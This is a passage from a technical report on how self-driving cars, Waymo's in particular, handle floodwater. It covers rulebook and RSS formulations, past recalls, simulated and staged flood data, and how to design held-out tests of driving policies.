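The AJC's unanswered question about a flood from a burst water main is a good test of all four rules because the flood doesn't depend on the weather. If a pipe breaks on a dry day and fills an underpass, no forecast or flash flood alert will cover it, so service continues. The map helps only if Waymo has permanently excluded that underpass. The sharing rule protects only the cars that come after the first one. The stop trigger works if the first car happens to be moving slowly.

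When the weather rules don't apply, the car has to detect the water and its driving policy has to stop the car. That combination failed in San Antonio. An answer from Waymo would have shown how much the company trusts its driving software in that situation.

### A flood rule in a ranked rulebook

Rules can also conflict. For example, a car may be unable to stay out of deep water, stay on its side of a double line and avoid blocking traffic all at once. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method for handling such conflicts that they used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy, a company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv.

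In a rulebook, a rule is a function r that scores each possible outcome x by how badly the outcome breaks the rule. An outcome includes the paths of the car and of everyone around it, and r(x) = 0 means full compliance. For a speed limit, the score could be the number of seconds the car spends above the limit, so that a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible. Even if every option is bad, the planner still picks the least bad one.

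Engineers then rank the rules. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y, x breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly. When the rules form a single ordered list, the planner compares the two outcomes' scores on each rule, starting from the top, and stops at the first difference. For example, a car may cross a double line to avoid an obstacle because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line.

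A flood rule for this scheme could be

F(x) = max(0, d(x) − 0.10 m)

where d(x) is the deepest water that the car enters in outcome x, and 0.10 m is an invented allowance for puddles. Suppose that the water ahead is 0.40 m deep. The columns below run from the highest-ranked rule to the lowest:

| Action | Collision (expected impact speed) | Flood, F | Double line crossed | Time blocking the lane |
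|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through | 0 | 0.30 m | 0 | 0 |
| Turn round | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stop in the lane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 s |

The flood rule eliminates driving through and the line rule eliminates turning round, so the car stops in its lane. If the last two rules swapped places, it would turn round, which is probably the better choice on an empty road. Stopping can also hold up the drivers behind, as the Waymo on Oak Street did.

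The rules take water depth from d(x), and the ranking can't correct a bad estimate. If the car measures 0.08 m when the true depth is 0.40 m, driving through scores zero on every rule, so the car chooses it under any ranking. Engineers could use the deepest plausible value instead of the best estimate. With an uncertainty of 0.20 m, an estimate of 0.08 m becomes 0.28 m and the car stays out, but it would also stay out of many harmless murky puddles.

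A strict ranking that puts avoiding collisions above avoiding floodwater could also send a car into a flood when another car is close behind. Suppose that stopping brings a 1 percent chance of a rear-end collision at 10 mph, which is an expected impact speed of 0.1 mph. Turning round is no safer, because the car has to stop first. Driving on has an expected impact speed of 0, so the car drives into the water, however deep it is. Waymo issued a recall over this behaviour, but nobody outside the company knows whether its software ranks hazards this way.

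Moving the flood rule to the top is worse, since the car would then hit a cyclist to avoid 11 cm of water. The method also allows engineers to give the two rules the same rank and add their weighted scores. But to choose the weights, they would have to decide how many centimetres of water are as bad as a given impact, just as they would in the penalty calculation.

Another possibility, from Censi and colleagues, is to rank collisions by fault. In one of their simulations, two vehicles appear about 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, one in each lane, and the car can't stop in time. When all collisions count equally, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to brake. When avoiding at-fault collisions takes priority, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving the wrong way. A flood rule could rank below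 avoiding at-fault collisions and above avoiding other collisions. The car would then stop for deep water even with a tailgater behind it, since the tailgater would be at fault. If the car were an empty taxi, stopping would put the people in the tailgating car at some risk to protect only the taxi.

Censi and colleagues prove that adding a new rule at the lowest rank is certain to leave all earlier preferences intact. But a flood rule would be useless there, because the car would drive through a flood to avoid crossing a lane line. The rule has to go near the top, so engineers then have to recheck decisions that the car got right before.

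### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, set out a narrower kind of rule in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses the legal duty to take reasonable care in mathematical terms. It starts from five rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

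The first of these becomes a minimum distance to the car in front:

distance = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² ÷ (2b) − u² ÷ (2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at no less than b. The front car brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

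For two cars travelling at 40 mph (17.9 metres per second), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the formula gives a minimum gap of about 34 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car which brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too short will never hit the front car, provided the front car doesn't brake harder than B or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem-proving program to check that cars following the model don't collide along the direction of the lane, and transfers the proof to code that can run in a simulator.

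The five rules concern other road users and don't mention water, but engineers could treat the edge of a flood as the back of a parked car. With u = 0, the safe distance is then 54 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the settings can differ on wet roads, ice and snow. If rain reduces the braking that the car can count on from 4 to 3 metres per second squared, the distance grows to 69 m. Engineers can therefore use RSS to calculate when a car should start braking for a flood, but something else must first determine that the water is a flood and not a puddle.

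RSS also addresses the fear of stopping in a fast lane. It requires drivers to leave enough room for the car ahead to brake at any rate up to B. If a robotaxi brakes for water at 4 m/s² when B is 8 m/s², a driver who hits it from behind is responsible. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but RSS aims only to keep a car from causing crashes, and the robotaxi can still be hit because real drivers tailgate.

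### How other repairs have held up

Waymo has repaired several other special cases since late 2025, and they give some idea of how a final flood repair might fare.

The school-bus recall began when an update to another part of the software triggered the rule against obstructing buses at the wrong time. The rule had worked before. In the first known case, on 22 September 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then went on while the bus's stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's published report. Police issued 12 citations for such events between 25 September and 14 November. The repair reached every affected car by 17 November. It stopped the software from giving clearing the way priority over staying stopped, which in a rulebook would be a change in the order of two rules.

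The incidents continued. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of the repair, covering 2,895 cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured the Austin district that its updates would solve the problem, according to a letter from the district's lawyer cited by The Robot Report. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is mildly encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays and not every violation leads to a citation.

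One incident after the repair shows how a car with the correct priority can still take the wrong action. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading students. It sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No" and the car drove past the bus, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The rule about staying still for a bus did not prevent this because the car treated the signals as off after the worker's reply. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

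Waymo decided to recall its software over freeway construction zones after an earlier fix did not keep all its cars out of them. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's report. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall on 8 June. The new software, which reached the whole driverless fleet by 29 June, ranks construction zones higher relative to other freeway hazards.

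If closed lanes and construction zones count as the same problem, that repair lasted about three months. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymos were involved in eight incidents with closed freeway lanes, Rivers reports. On 6 November the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide. It filed the closed-lane recall on 19 November and is still working on a remedy.

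Nobody has published how many closed lanes the cars handled correctly during the 40 days in which the eleven incidents happened, so the June software might have cut the error rate sharply while still leaving some errors. But Waymo twice thought a problem was under control and soon met another version of it, first with cones in place of ramp signs and then with closed lanes in place of construction zones, and floods vary at least as much as these closures do.

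The fourth case is too recent to judge. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall. A car following a flood rule needs a similar memory of what it has detected, because a passing truck can hide the water for a few seconds.

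In both the flood recall and the closed-lane recall, Waymo's interim fix was to keep cars away from the hazard. Such restrictions are blunt, but keeping cars off freeways does prevent them from entering closed freeway lanes. More targeted fixes, which let cars keep driving and tried to improve how they drove, have worked less well.

### The dispute over rules and learning

The best argument for rules is that they can be put in place quickly. Waymo's flood restrictions took effect on the day of the accident, whereas its construction-zone software took about six weeks from the May incidents to reach every car. Engineers can also write a rule without recordings of floods. They can take a depth limit of 0.3 m from tank tests on real cars, whereas a network would need many examples to learn the same limit.

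People can also read a rule. If a car with the rule F enters deep water, an investigator can check the depth estimate, the 0.10 m allowance and the ranking, and find out which was wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the actions of systems built from data are hard to explain after someone has died. They also argue that to show a rate of one death per billion hours by driving alone, a company would need about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and would have to start again after every change to the planning software. Tesla's customers now drive a billion hours in about eight months, by Elluswamy's figure, so the amount of driving is less of an obstacle than it was, but starting again is still a problem because companies change their software far more often than every eight months.

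Elluswamy, by contrast, claims that even the choice of whether to drive around a puddle is too subtle to write down. The flood measures support him to some extent. Each needs a threshold (a speed limit, a depth, a level of rain), and it is easy to find cases just on the wrong side of it. The rules also don't cover parking lots or burst pipes.

Rules can also conflict with one another, as the school-bus recall showed. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their production software and estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. That increase would raise the number of pairs that could conflict from 105 to 19,900. They propose sorting the rules into about a dozen ranked groups, which saves engineers from ranking each pair separately, but engineers still have to settle conflicts within a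 group. The rules also need upkeep because roads get new drains and speed limits, and a list of flood-prone roads will slowly become wrong if nobody revises it.

Hand-written rules and learning can be combined. Censi and colleagues give hand-written safety rules the highest priority and let the car learn some lower-priority rules from data, such as how much room to leave when passing an obstacle. They argue that a car built this way can adapt to local habits without compromising safety, even if someone tampers with the training data. For floods, this would mean a learned policy decides which puddles to drive through, within a fixed rule that forbids entering deep water.

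Putting a hand-written flood rule at the top protects the car from bad lessons in the lower rules, but the top rule still depends on an estimate of the water's depth. That estimate will usually come from a trained network, and if the network underestimates the depth, the rule can let the car drive into the flood. The car still relies on learning, but to estimate depth rather than to decide whether to stop. Depth estimates are easier to test because engineers can check them against measured depths. Only restrictions that use no onboard perception, such as a permanent map exclusion, avoid the problem altogether.

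### What a rule shows about the learned part

If a car avoids a flooded road because people who knew that the road floods in heavy rain removed it from the car's map, this is not evidence about the car's driving policy.

This makes incident counts hard to interpret. Suppose the fleet used to encounter 100 flooded high-speed roads a year and drove into 10 of them. If restrictions cut encounters to 10, the fleet would drive into about one, a 90 percent drop in incidents with no change in the driving policy. To measure the policy itself, Waymo would have to divide failures by encounters, and it has published neither number.

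The stop trigger raises the same difficulty within a single drive, because on video a car that stops when a sensor detects water under it looks the same as one whose policy recognised the danger a little late. Engineers could tell the two apart by checking the logs for whether the policy had already proposed a path that stopped. They could also rerun the drive in a simulator with the trigger switched off. If the car still turns round, the policy has learned something useful about water, but if it drives on, the good behaviour at Oyster Point came entirely from the trigger.

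The restrictions don't show that the learned part of the system has learned nothing about the danger of floods. A company that has just lost a car in a creek would sensibly keep the others away from floods even if the fault were a single badly chosen penalty. But the restrictions remained Waymo's only announced remedy for more than seven months, which suggests that the underlying problem was hard to fix or that the fix was hard to verify. The restrictions may have made both harder, because cars that avoid flooded roads produce no data on how they would behave there.

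## Simulated floods and deliberately collected flood data

A company that keeps its cars away from floods has to get its flood data by simulating floods, searching old recordings for them, or sending people out to film them. Simulation puts nobody in danger and can supply as many floods as a driving policy needs for training, but the policy also learns the simulator's errors.

### How a world model makes a flood

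A world model generates a drive in short steps. At each step it takes the sensor readings so far, the car's latest action and a description of the scene, and draws the next readings from a range of likely ones:

next readings ~ p(next readings | readings so far, car's action, description)

The driving system receives these readings as if they came from its own sensors and chooses an action, which the model uses for the next step. If the car brakes, the flood ahead approaches more slowly. An ordinary recording can't change like this, because the water in it always approaches at the speed of the car that filmed it.

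Waymo announced its own version, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. Engineers can describe a scene with a text prompt, edit the road layout and the positions of other vehicles, or start from a real drive and change what the car did. The model builds on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. The water in a generated flood may therefore be based more on Genie 3's training videos than on anything Waymo's cars have recorded.

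The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation, which Waymo describes as its most realistic and factual method. This could be useful for floods because many drivers have posted videos of themselves crossing floodwater. In simulation, the driving system could encounter the same water and respond differently. But dashcams don't record lidar, so the model has to generate that data, and few of these videos include a measurement of the water's depth.

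Small errors can also build up. Waymo says that quality is harder to maintain in longer simulations. If a model generates ten steps a second and each step moves the edge of the water 10 cm too far up the road, the edge will be 5 m out of place after five seconds. On a 5 percent slope, that makes the water 25 cm too deep.

### Waymo's submerged cul-de-sac

Waymo's published examples of simulated scenes included a tornado, an elephant and a suburban cul-de-sac completely under "stagnant flood water", with furniture floating in it. About ten weeks later, one of its cars drove into the flood in San Antonio.

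Waymo says that simulating rare scenes prepares its driving system for them, but not how many floods it simulated or whether it used any of them in training. The cul-de-sac clip may have been only a demonstration, so it doesn't show that Waymo trained its cars on floods and the training failed. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation.

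The scene also differs from the San Antonio flood. Cars drive slowly in a cul-de-sac, and the water in this one was still. It covered the whole street, leaving no dry road to stop on. In San Antonio, the car approached on a 40 mph road, and the water carried it into a creek. A policy trained only in places like the cul-de-sac might learn to creep or turn round at low speed but still drive into a flood on a fast road. Waymo's defect did concern faster roads, but a policy with no flood training could have had it too.

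The clip shows that Waymo could already simulate deep water on a street before the accident, so it could have given its cars some practice even if it lacked recordings of real floods. How much that practice would have helped depends on whether the simulated water looked realistic and affected each sensor and the car's motion as real water would.

### Making the water look right

Researchers began adding floods to street photographs to show people what climate change might do to their neighbourhoods. *ClimateGAN* (2021) uses one network to mark where the water would go and another to paint it in. It can't control the amount of water, so it is a poor source of examples for judging depth.

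*ClimateNeRF* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2022) builds a three-dimensional model of a scene from several photographs and adds a flat water surface at a chosen height, with simulated ripples. To colour a pixel, the software follows a ray from the camera into the scene. If the ray hits the water, the software bounces it off and finds what it hits next, so the water reflects the actual buildings and trees. The water level also stays the same as the camera moves. Both properties matter for driving, because water 50 m away looks mostly like whatever it reflects. The test scenes included some from KITTI-360, a driving dataset.

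Newer image generators need only one photograph, but they often get the water depth wrong. *Physics-aware Masked Diffusion-based Flood Simulation for Urban Fisheye Disaster Detection* (Odonchimed, Enkhbayar and colleagues, 2026) tested four generators on adding floodwater between 0.2 and 4 m deep to traffic-camera images. With only a written instruction, the two best, Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-2, produced realistic pictures, but the water was often visibly too high or too low. The researchers then estimated the height of every point in the scene, marked everything below the requested waterline, and instructed the generators to add water only there. This brought the water closer to the right level, though GPT-Image-2's pictures of water shallower than 1 m were rated more useful without the marking.

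Three people rated the 480 pictures and often disagreed about whether the water was physically plausible. Their agreement was 0.30 overall and only 0.10 at a depth of 0.5 m, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A small car floats at about that depth, so the ratings were least reliable where accuracy matters most for a driving simulator. Odonchimed and colleagues suggest comparing the waterline with objects of known size instead.

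Matching the colours of real photographs is easier but proves less, because an image with the right average colours can still have the waterline in the wrong place. Fuad and Qian rendered about 2.8 million flood images in a game engine and compared samples of them with real flood photographs. Their first set was much too dark, with an average brightness of 86 on a scale that runs to 255, compared with 120 for the real photographs. A later set reached 102 and matched the real photographs' average colour saturation almost exactly.

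Colour differences between simulated and real images become a problem when developers mix simulated floods with real recordings of dry roads. A network can then learn to detect the look of the game engine instead of the water. It would score very well in training but drive into a real flood, because every real image in its training data showed a dry road. Rendering dry roads and harmless puddles in the same engine removes that shortcut.

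### What each sensor would register

A simulated flood that looks realistic in camera images may still produce the wrong lidar data. Over real floodwater, many laser pulses never return to the sensor. Early simulators calculated where each pulse would land and recorded a point there, as if every surface sent some light back. *LiDARsim* (2020) added a network that predicts which pulses will not return. The simulator in *Learning to Simulate Realistic LiDARs* (2022) learned from Waymo's recordings to leave out points on car windows.

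A network like this can learn about windows because its recordings contain many of them. If the recordings contain hardly any floods, it may generate solid road where a real lidar would record a gap. A driving policy trained on that data would receive camera images showing water and lidar data showing firm ground, and could learn to rely on the lidar over the camera.

Engineers can instead write the rule for reflections by hand. *Analyzing Infrastructure LiDAR Placement with Realistic LiDAR Simulation Library* (2022) describes software that removes points from smooth surfaces such as water and glass, then replaces some of them with mirror images of nearby objects. The researchers set the proportion, using 50 percent in their example of a glossy wall. On real water, the proportion would change with the angle, the ripples and whatever stands behind the pool.

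For a thin film of water, optics gives a better answer. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* follows a pulse as it enters the film, hits the asphalt and either escapes or bounces back down for another try. Adding up all the bounces gives

returned share = T(in) × ρ × T(out) ÷ (1 − ρ × R)

Here T(in) and T(out) are the shares of light that pass through the surface on the way in and out, R is the share the surface reflects back down, and ρ is the share the asphalt reflects. For water 50 m from a sensor mounted 2 m high, about 22 percent of the light gets through the surface in each direction, and the surface reflects the other 78 percent. With dark asphalt that reflects 10 percent, the share that returns is 0.22 × 0.1 × 0.22 ÷ (1 − 0.1 × 0.78), or about 0.5 percent, compared with 10 percent when the same asphalt is dry. In a murky flood the light never reaches the asphalt,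 so a simulator needs a separate model for deep water.

*Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* (2023) simulates the spray that moving cars throw up on highways and models its effect on a Waymo lidar. The simulation moves the droplets in groups of ten to save computing time.

Nobody outside Waymo knows whether the World Model leaves a gap in the lidar data over water. The interactive lidar views in the announcement show an elephant and a city street, not the flood. Engineers could check this kind of simulator against FRED, the Australian dataset of flooded roads. Malone and colleagues recorded most of their sites both flooded and dry, and their files keep an entry for every laser pulse that failed to return. Engineers could add simulated water to a dry recording and compare the resulting gaps with those in the flooded recording of the same site.

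### What the water does to the car

Waymo says its World Model follows the driving inputs it receives. If the simulated car still responded normally to those inputs in half a metre of water, the driving policy would learn that it can drive through, so the simulator has to let the car stall, float or drift downstream.

Current world models have trouble with much simpler physics. *VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of them on emergency braking, lane changes and other manoeuvres at four levels of road friction, and compared the results with those from CarSim, a detailed simulator of tyres and suspension. Ten came within 20 percent of the reference score for the car's path. But none reached 92 percent of the reference score on a group of tests that covered whether the motion was physically possible and whether it changed correctly with conditions such as friction. The videos' visual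 quality was only weakly related to how well the car's motion obeyed physics.

*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) also found that models with convincing textures often violated physics. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026) found a similar problem with collisions, where scores based on appearance missed most of the physical failures. None of these benchmarks appears to include a flood, but models that simulate a slippery road poorly are unlikely to simulate a floating car well.

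One of the *VehDyn* tests would be easy to adapt. Tyres can only produce a limited acceleration, equal to the friction coefficient μ times gravity g, and the test counts how often a generated car exceeds it. In water, buoyancy lowers the limit:

largest acceleration from the tyres = μ × g × (W − B) ÷ W

where W is the car's weight and B is the buoyancy. With μ at 0.6, the limit on a road without standing water is 5.9 metres per second squared. The 2,200 kg car in the box model loses 1,200 kg of its weight on the tyres in 0.30 m of water, which lowers the limit to 2.7. A generated car that swerved at 4 metres per second squared in that water would pass the ordinary test and fail this one.

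Developers are already making world models less likely to follow impossible instructions. PhyGenesis, the model in *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories* (2026), generates video and also accounts for whether the requested path is feasible. Doing the same for floods would require a model of the forces on the car.

Carmakers simulate those forces when they design cars. *Volume and Mass Conservation in Lagrangian Meshfree Methods* (2023) includes a simulation of a car crossing a shallow pool. Simulations like this can show how much water gets into the air intake, but they are too slow for training a driving policy, because a few seconds of motion can take hours to compute.

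*Geometry-Aware Surrogate for Real-Time Hydrodynamics Estimation of Autonomous Ground Vehicles* (Waheed, Gallantree and Hasnain, 2026) describes a network trained to imitate slow, detailed water simulations of two off-road robots. The simulations varied the depth, speed, flow direction and density of the water. The network predicts the force on each part of the vehicle in under a millisecond. In simulations it hadn't trained on, its typical error was 13 percent for the force along the vehicle and 3 to 12 percent for the vertical force.

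The researchers then drove a full-scale vehicle through water at several depths and fed its recorded motion to the network. As expected, the predicted drag rose with the square of the speed and the predicted buoyancy rose in proportion to the depth. This test checks the pattern of the forces more than their size. The training simulations covered speeds only up to 4 metres per second and depths only up to 0.40 m. Drag at 40 mph would be about 20 times as large as at 4 metres per second, so the network would need retraining before anyone used it for the approach in San Antonio.

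With that training, a simulator could use one program to calculate the car's motion and another to draw what the cameras see along the way, as *VehDyn* does. Slight visual errors in the generated video would then not cause the car to cross water that should have stopped it.

### Whether synthetic floods help with real ones

In *MultiFloodSynth*, Kang, Jung and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of adding synthetic flood images to real ones. They rendered 70,117 images and combined them with an existing set of 2,000 real ones to train networks that find vehicles and grade how far each is under water. The score below is mean average precision, which rises when a network finds more of the vehicles, grades them correctly and raises fewer false alarms. Recall is the percentage of vehicles found.

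| Training images | Small network, score | Small network, recall | Large network, score | Large network, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 33.2 | 43.8 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| Synthetic only | 7.4 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 14.4 |
| Both | 35.8 | 41.8 | 58.6 | 57.8 |

Adding the synthetic images raised the score by 2 to 3 points because there were fewer false alarms. But recall fell slightly in both networks, meaning they missed a few more vehicles, which is the worse mistake for a car approaching a flood. Kang and colleagues give only one result for each set-up, so some of these small differences may be due to chance. They also don't say which images they tested on, though the results suggest that the images were real.

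The synthetic images failed much more clearly when used alone. They scored 93 percent as high as real photographs on an automatic measure of realism, yet networks trained only on them scored less than a quarter as well as those trained on real photographs. So a high realism score is poor evidence that synthetic floods will be useful.

Fuad and Qian got better results with rendered floods, and their depth model worked well on real photographs. But they started from a model already trained on a huge number of real pictures, and sorting photographs into three depth levels is easier than Kang and colleagues' task. Synthetic floods may work best for teaching a model to measure something it can already recognise.

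All of these results concern perception. Waymo's simplified model and Xiaomi's DriveZero improved at driving by using rare or simulated scenes, but the gains were small and averaged over many kinds of scene, so the models' handling of floods may have improved a lot or not at all.

### Finding floods in the logs

A robotaxi company's own recordings don't have the problems of simulated water, but someone has to find the floods in them. Suppose a fleet has recorded 100 million miles, of which 100 are flooded. If search software catches 90 of those and also flags 0.1 percent of everything else, about the proportion that Waymo's software picked out for its public dataset, reviewers have roughly 100,000 clips to check. At a minute per clip, the review takes about 1,700 hours.

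Using weather records to limit the search to rainy periods makes it much faster. If 1 percent of the miles were driven during or just after heavy rain, and those miles include 80 of the 100 flooded ones, the same software flags about 1,070 clips, 72 of which show flooded roads. Checking them all takes 18 hours. This search would miss floods caused by burst water mains or by creeks that rise after rain elsewhere, so a small random sample of footage from dry days is worth adding.

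Another problem is that software finds only the floods it can already recognise. If the searching network misses brown water at dusk, the new training set will contain little of it, and the driving network may keep the same weakness. Engineers can avoid this by searching for what happened to the car, which doesn't depend on a camera recognising the water. They can look for sudden drag, wheels that spin without moving the car, a driver who turned round, a remote worker who had to reverse the car out, or a repair for water damage a few days later.

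Recordings from cars that entered a flood and got out, or stopped just short of one, are especially useful because they cover the whole approach. Waymo presumably has such recordings from Oyster Point and Atlanta. They need careful labels, because a policy trained to copy the path of a car that entered the water would learn to drive in. A labeller can mark where the water began and work backwards. A car travelling at 40 mph needs about 49 m to stop, a distance it covers in 2.7 seconds at that speed, so every moment more than 2.7 seconds before the water should be labelled with a corrected path that ends on dry road. Later moments should be labelled with hard braking, or with an escape route if there is one. After the water has gone, a surveyor can measure the road and use the recorded waterline to work out the depth.

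A world model could extend these recordings. Waymo says its model can start from a real event and generate images of what would follow if the car acted differently. The car's approach to the flooded road in San Antonio could become hundreds of simulated approaches in which it brakes earlier or later, but they would count as only one flood in testing because they all start from the same event.

### Driving to floods and staging them

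Filming real floods, as Malone and colleagues did for FRED, is slow because a team has to wait for a flood, reach it before it drains and return months later to record the same place dry. Malone's team sped up the labelling with software that copies an outline from one frame to the next, and people checked the results.

Stopping at the water's edge also means that the data doesn't show what entering deep water looks like or record the loss of grip. It lacks approaches at speed too, because a driver who has come to film a flood already knows it is there and slows down early. A policy trained on these recordings can learn that a car which has been slowing for several seconds usually stops. It could pass every test on such recordings and still fail to stop for a flood on a 40 mph road where nothing has slowed it down beforehand.

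Engineers can collect flood data without having people drive into floods at 40 mph, by using different methods for the approach to the water and the entry into it. They can measure what water does to a car with a tank or a winch and no driver, as the UNSW researchers showed. Carmakers already send prototypes through water troughs, though according to *A feature-preserving parallel particle generation method for complex geometries* (2025), such tests often can't capture how water flows into the vehicle. Waheed and colleagues warn that physical tests are expensive, hard to repeat exactly and risky for the hardware.

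The water only needs to look deep. On a closed course, a team could fill a shallow basin with 10 cm of brown water and stand shortened signposts and cut-down wheels in it, so that it looks half a metre deep. A car that failed to stop would get wet but wouldn't float. Even shallow water can leave a gap in the lidar data, so the method should work reasonably well for that sensor too. With clear water and ordinary signposts, the same basin could simulate a harmless puddle that the car should cross slowly.

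A driving policy trained on staged floods may learn cues that come from the staging. If every deep basin has the same concrete rim, for example, the policy may learn to stop for the rim instead of the water. To avoid this, teams would have to move the props, change the surroundings and also film the basin empty.

### A test that memorising would fail

A policy trained on any of this data should be tested at places that weren't in its training set. If the test frames are chosen at random, many will look almost the same as neighbouring frames used in training, so the policy can do well by memorising places. In the FRED benchmark, a random split of one site's images would not have shown how badly the trained network did at the other sites.

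Testers should therefore keep whole sites out of training. They should also keep out some depths and some kinds of water, one at a time, to find out which change causes a failure:

| Kept out of training | Used in the test | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sites | Familiar depths and water at new places | The policy remembers places |
| Depths above 0.30 m | 0.40 to 0.60 m at familiar sites | It treats a flood as a large puddle |
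| Moving water | A creek crossing at a familiar depth | It judges still water only |
| Brown water | A murky flood with no visible bottom | It treats unknown depth as shallow |

Each deep-water scene needs to be paired with a harmless scene from the same place, such as wet asphalt, a wide sheet of water 3 cm deep or a street full of reflections at night. Without these pairs, a policy that stops at all water would get a perfect score, even though it would behave like the Waymo that, according to a *New York Post* report quoted by Slashdot, stayed in the middle of a busy San Francisco intersection because it wouldn't go around an overflowing drain. The policy should get credit for a pair only if it stops for the deep water and keeps going in the harmless scene. Always stopping then scores zero, and deciding by coin toss scores about 25 percent.

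The car should approach each scene at a steady 25 mph in one run and a steady 40 mph in another, so that its recent motion provides no clue about the scene. It passes the deep-water test only if it stops on dry road or takes another route. Barricades, stopped traffic and flashing lights should appear equally often in both scenes of a pair.

A simulator can produce 288 different scenes by combining 12 new sites, four depths, three kinds of water, and day and night. These scenes would be very useful for finding out which conditions make the policy fail, but they come from only 12 places. If failures depend mostly on the place, the policy could pass every scene and still plausibly have a failure rate as high as 22 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 separate sites with no failures, and most of those sites would probably have to come from fleet recordings.

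If the same world model generates both the training floods and the test floods, the policy may learn how that model renders water. Testers should use a different generator, or real floods recorded after training ended. They should also check the simulator by repeating some of the scenes in a water-filled basin on a closed course. If the car stops in the simulator but drives into the basin, its simulated scores are poor evidence of how it will behave on real roads.

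Once engineers have studied a failure at a held-out site and changed the driving policy to fix it, that site belongs with the training data, and the next version of the software needs a new held-out site for testing.
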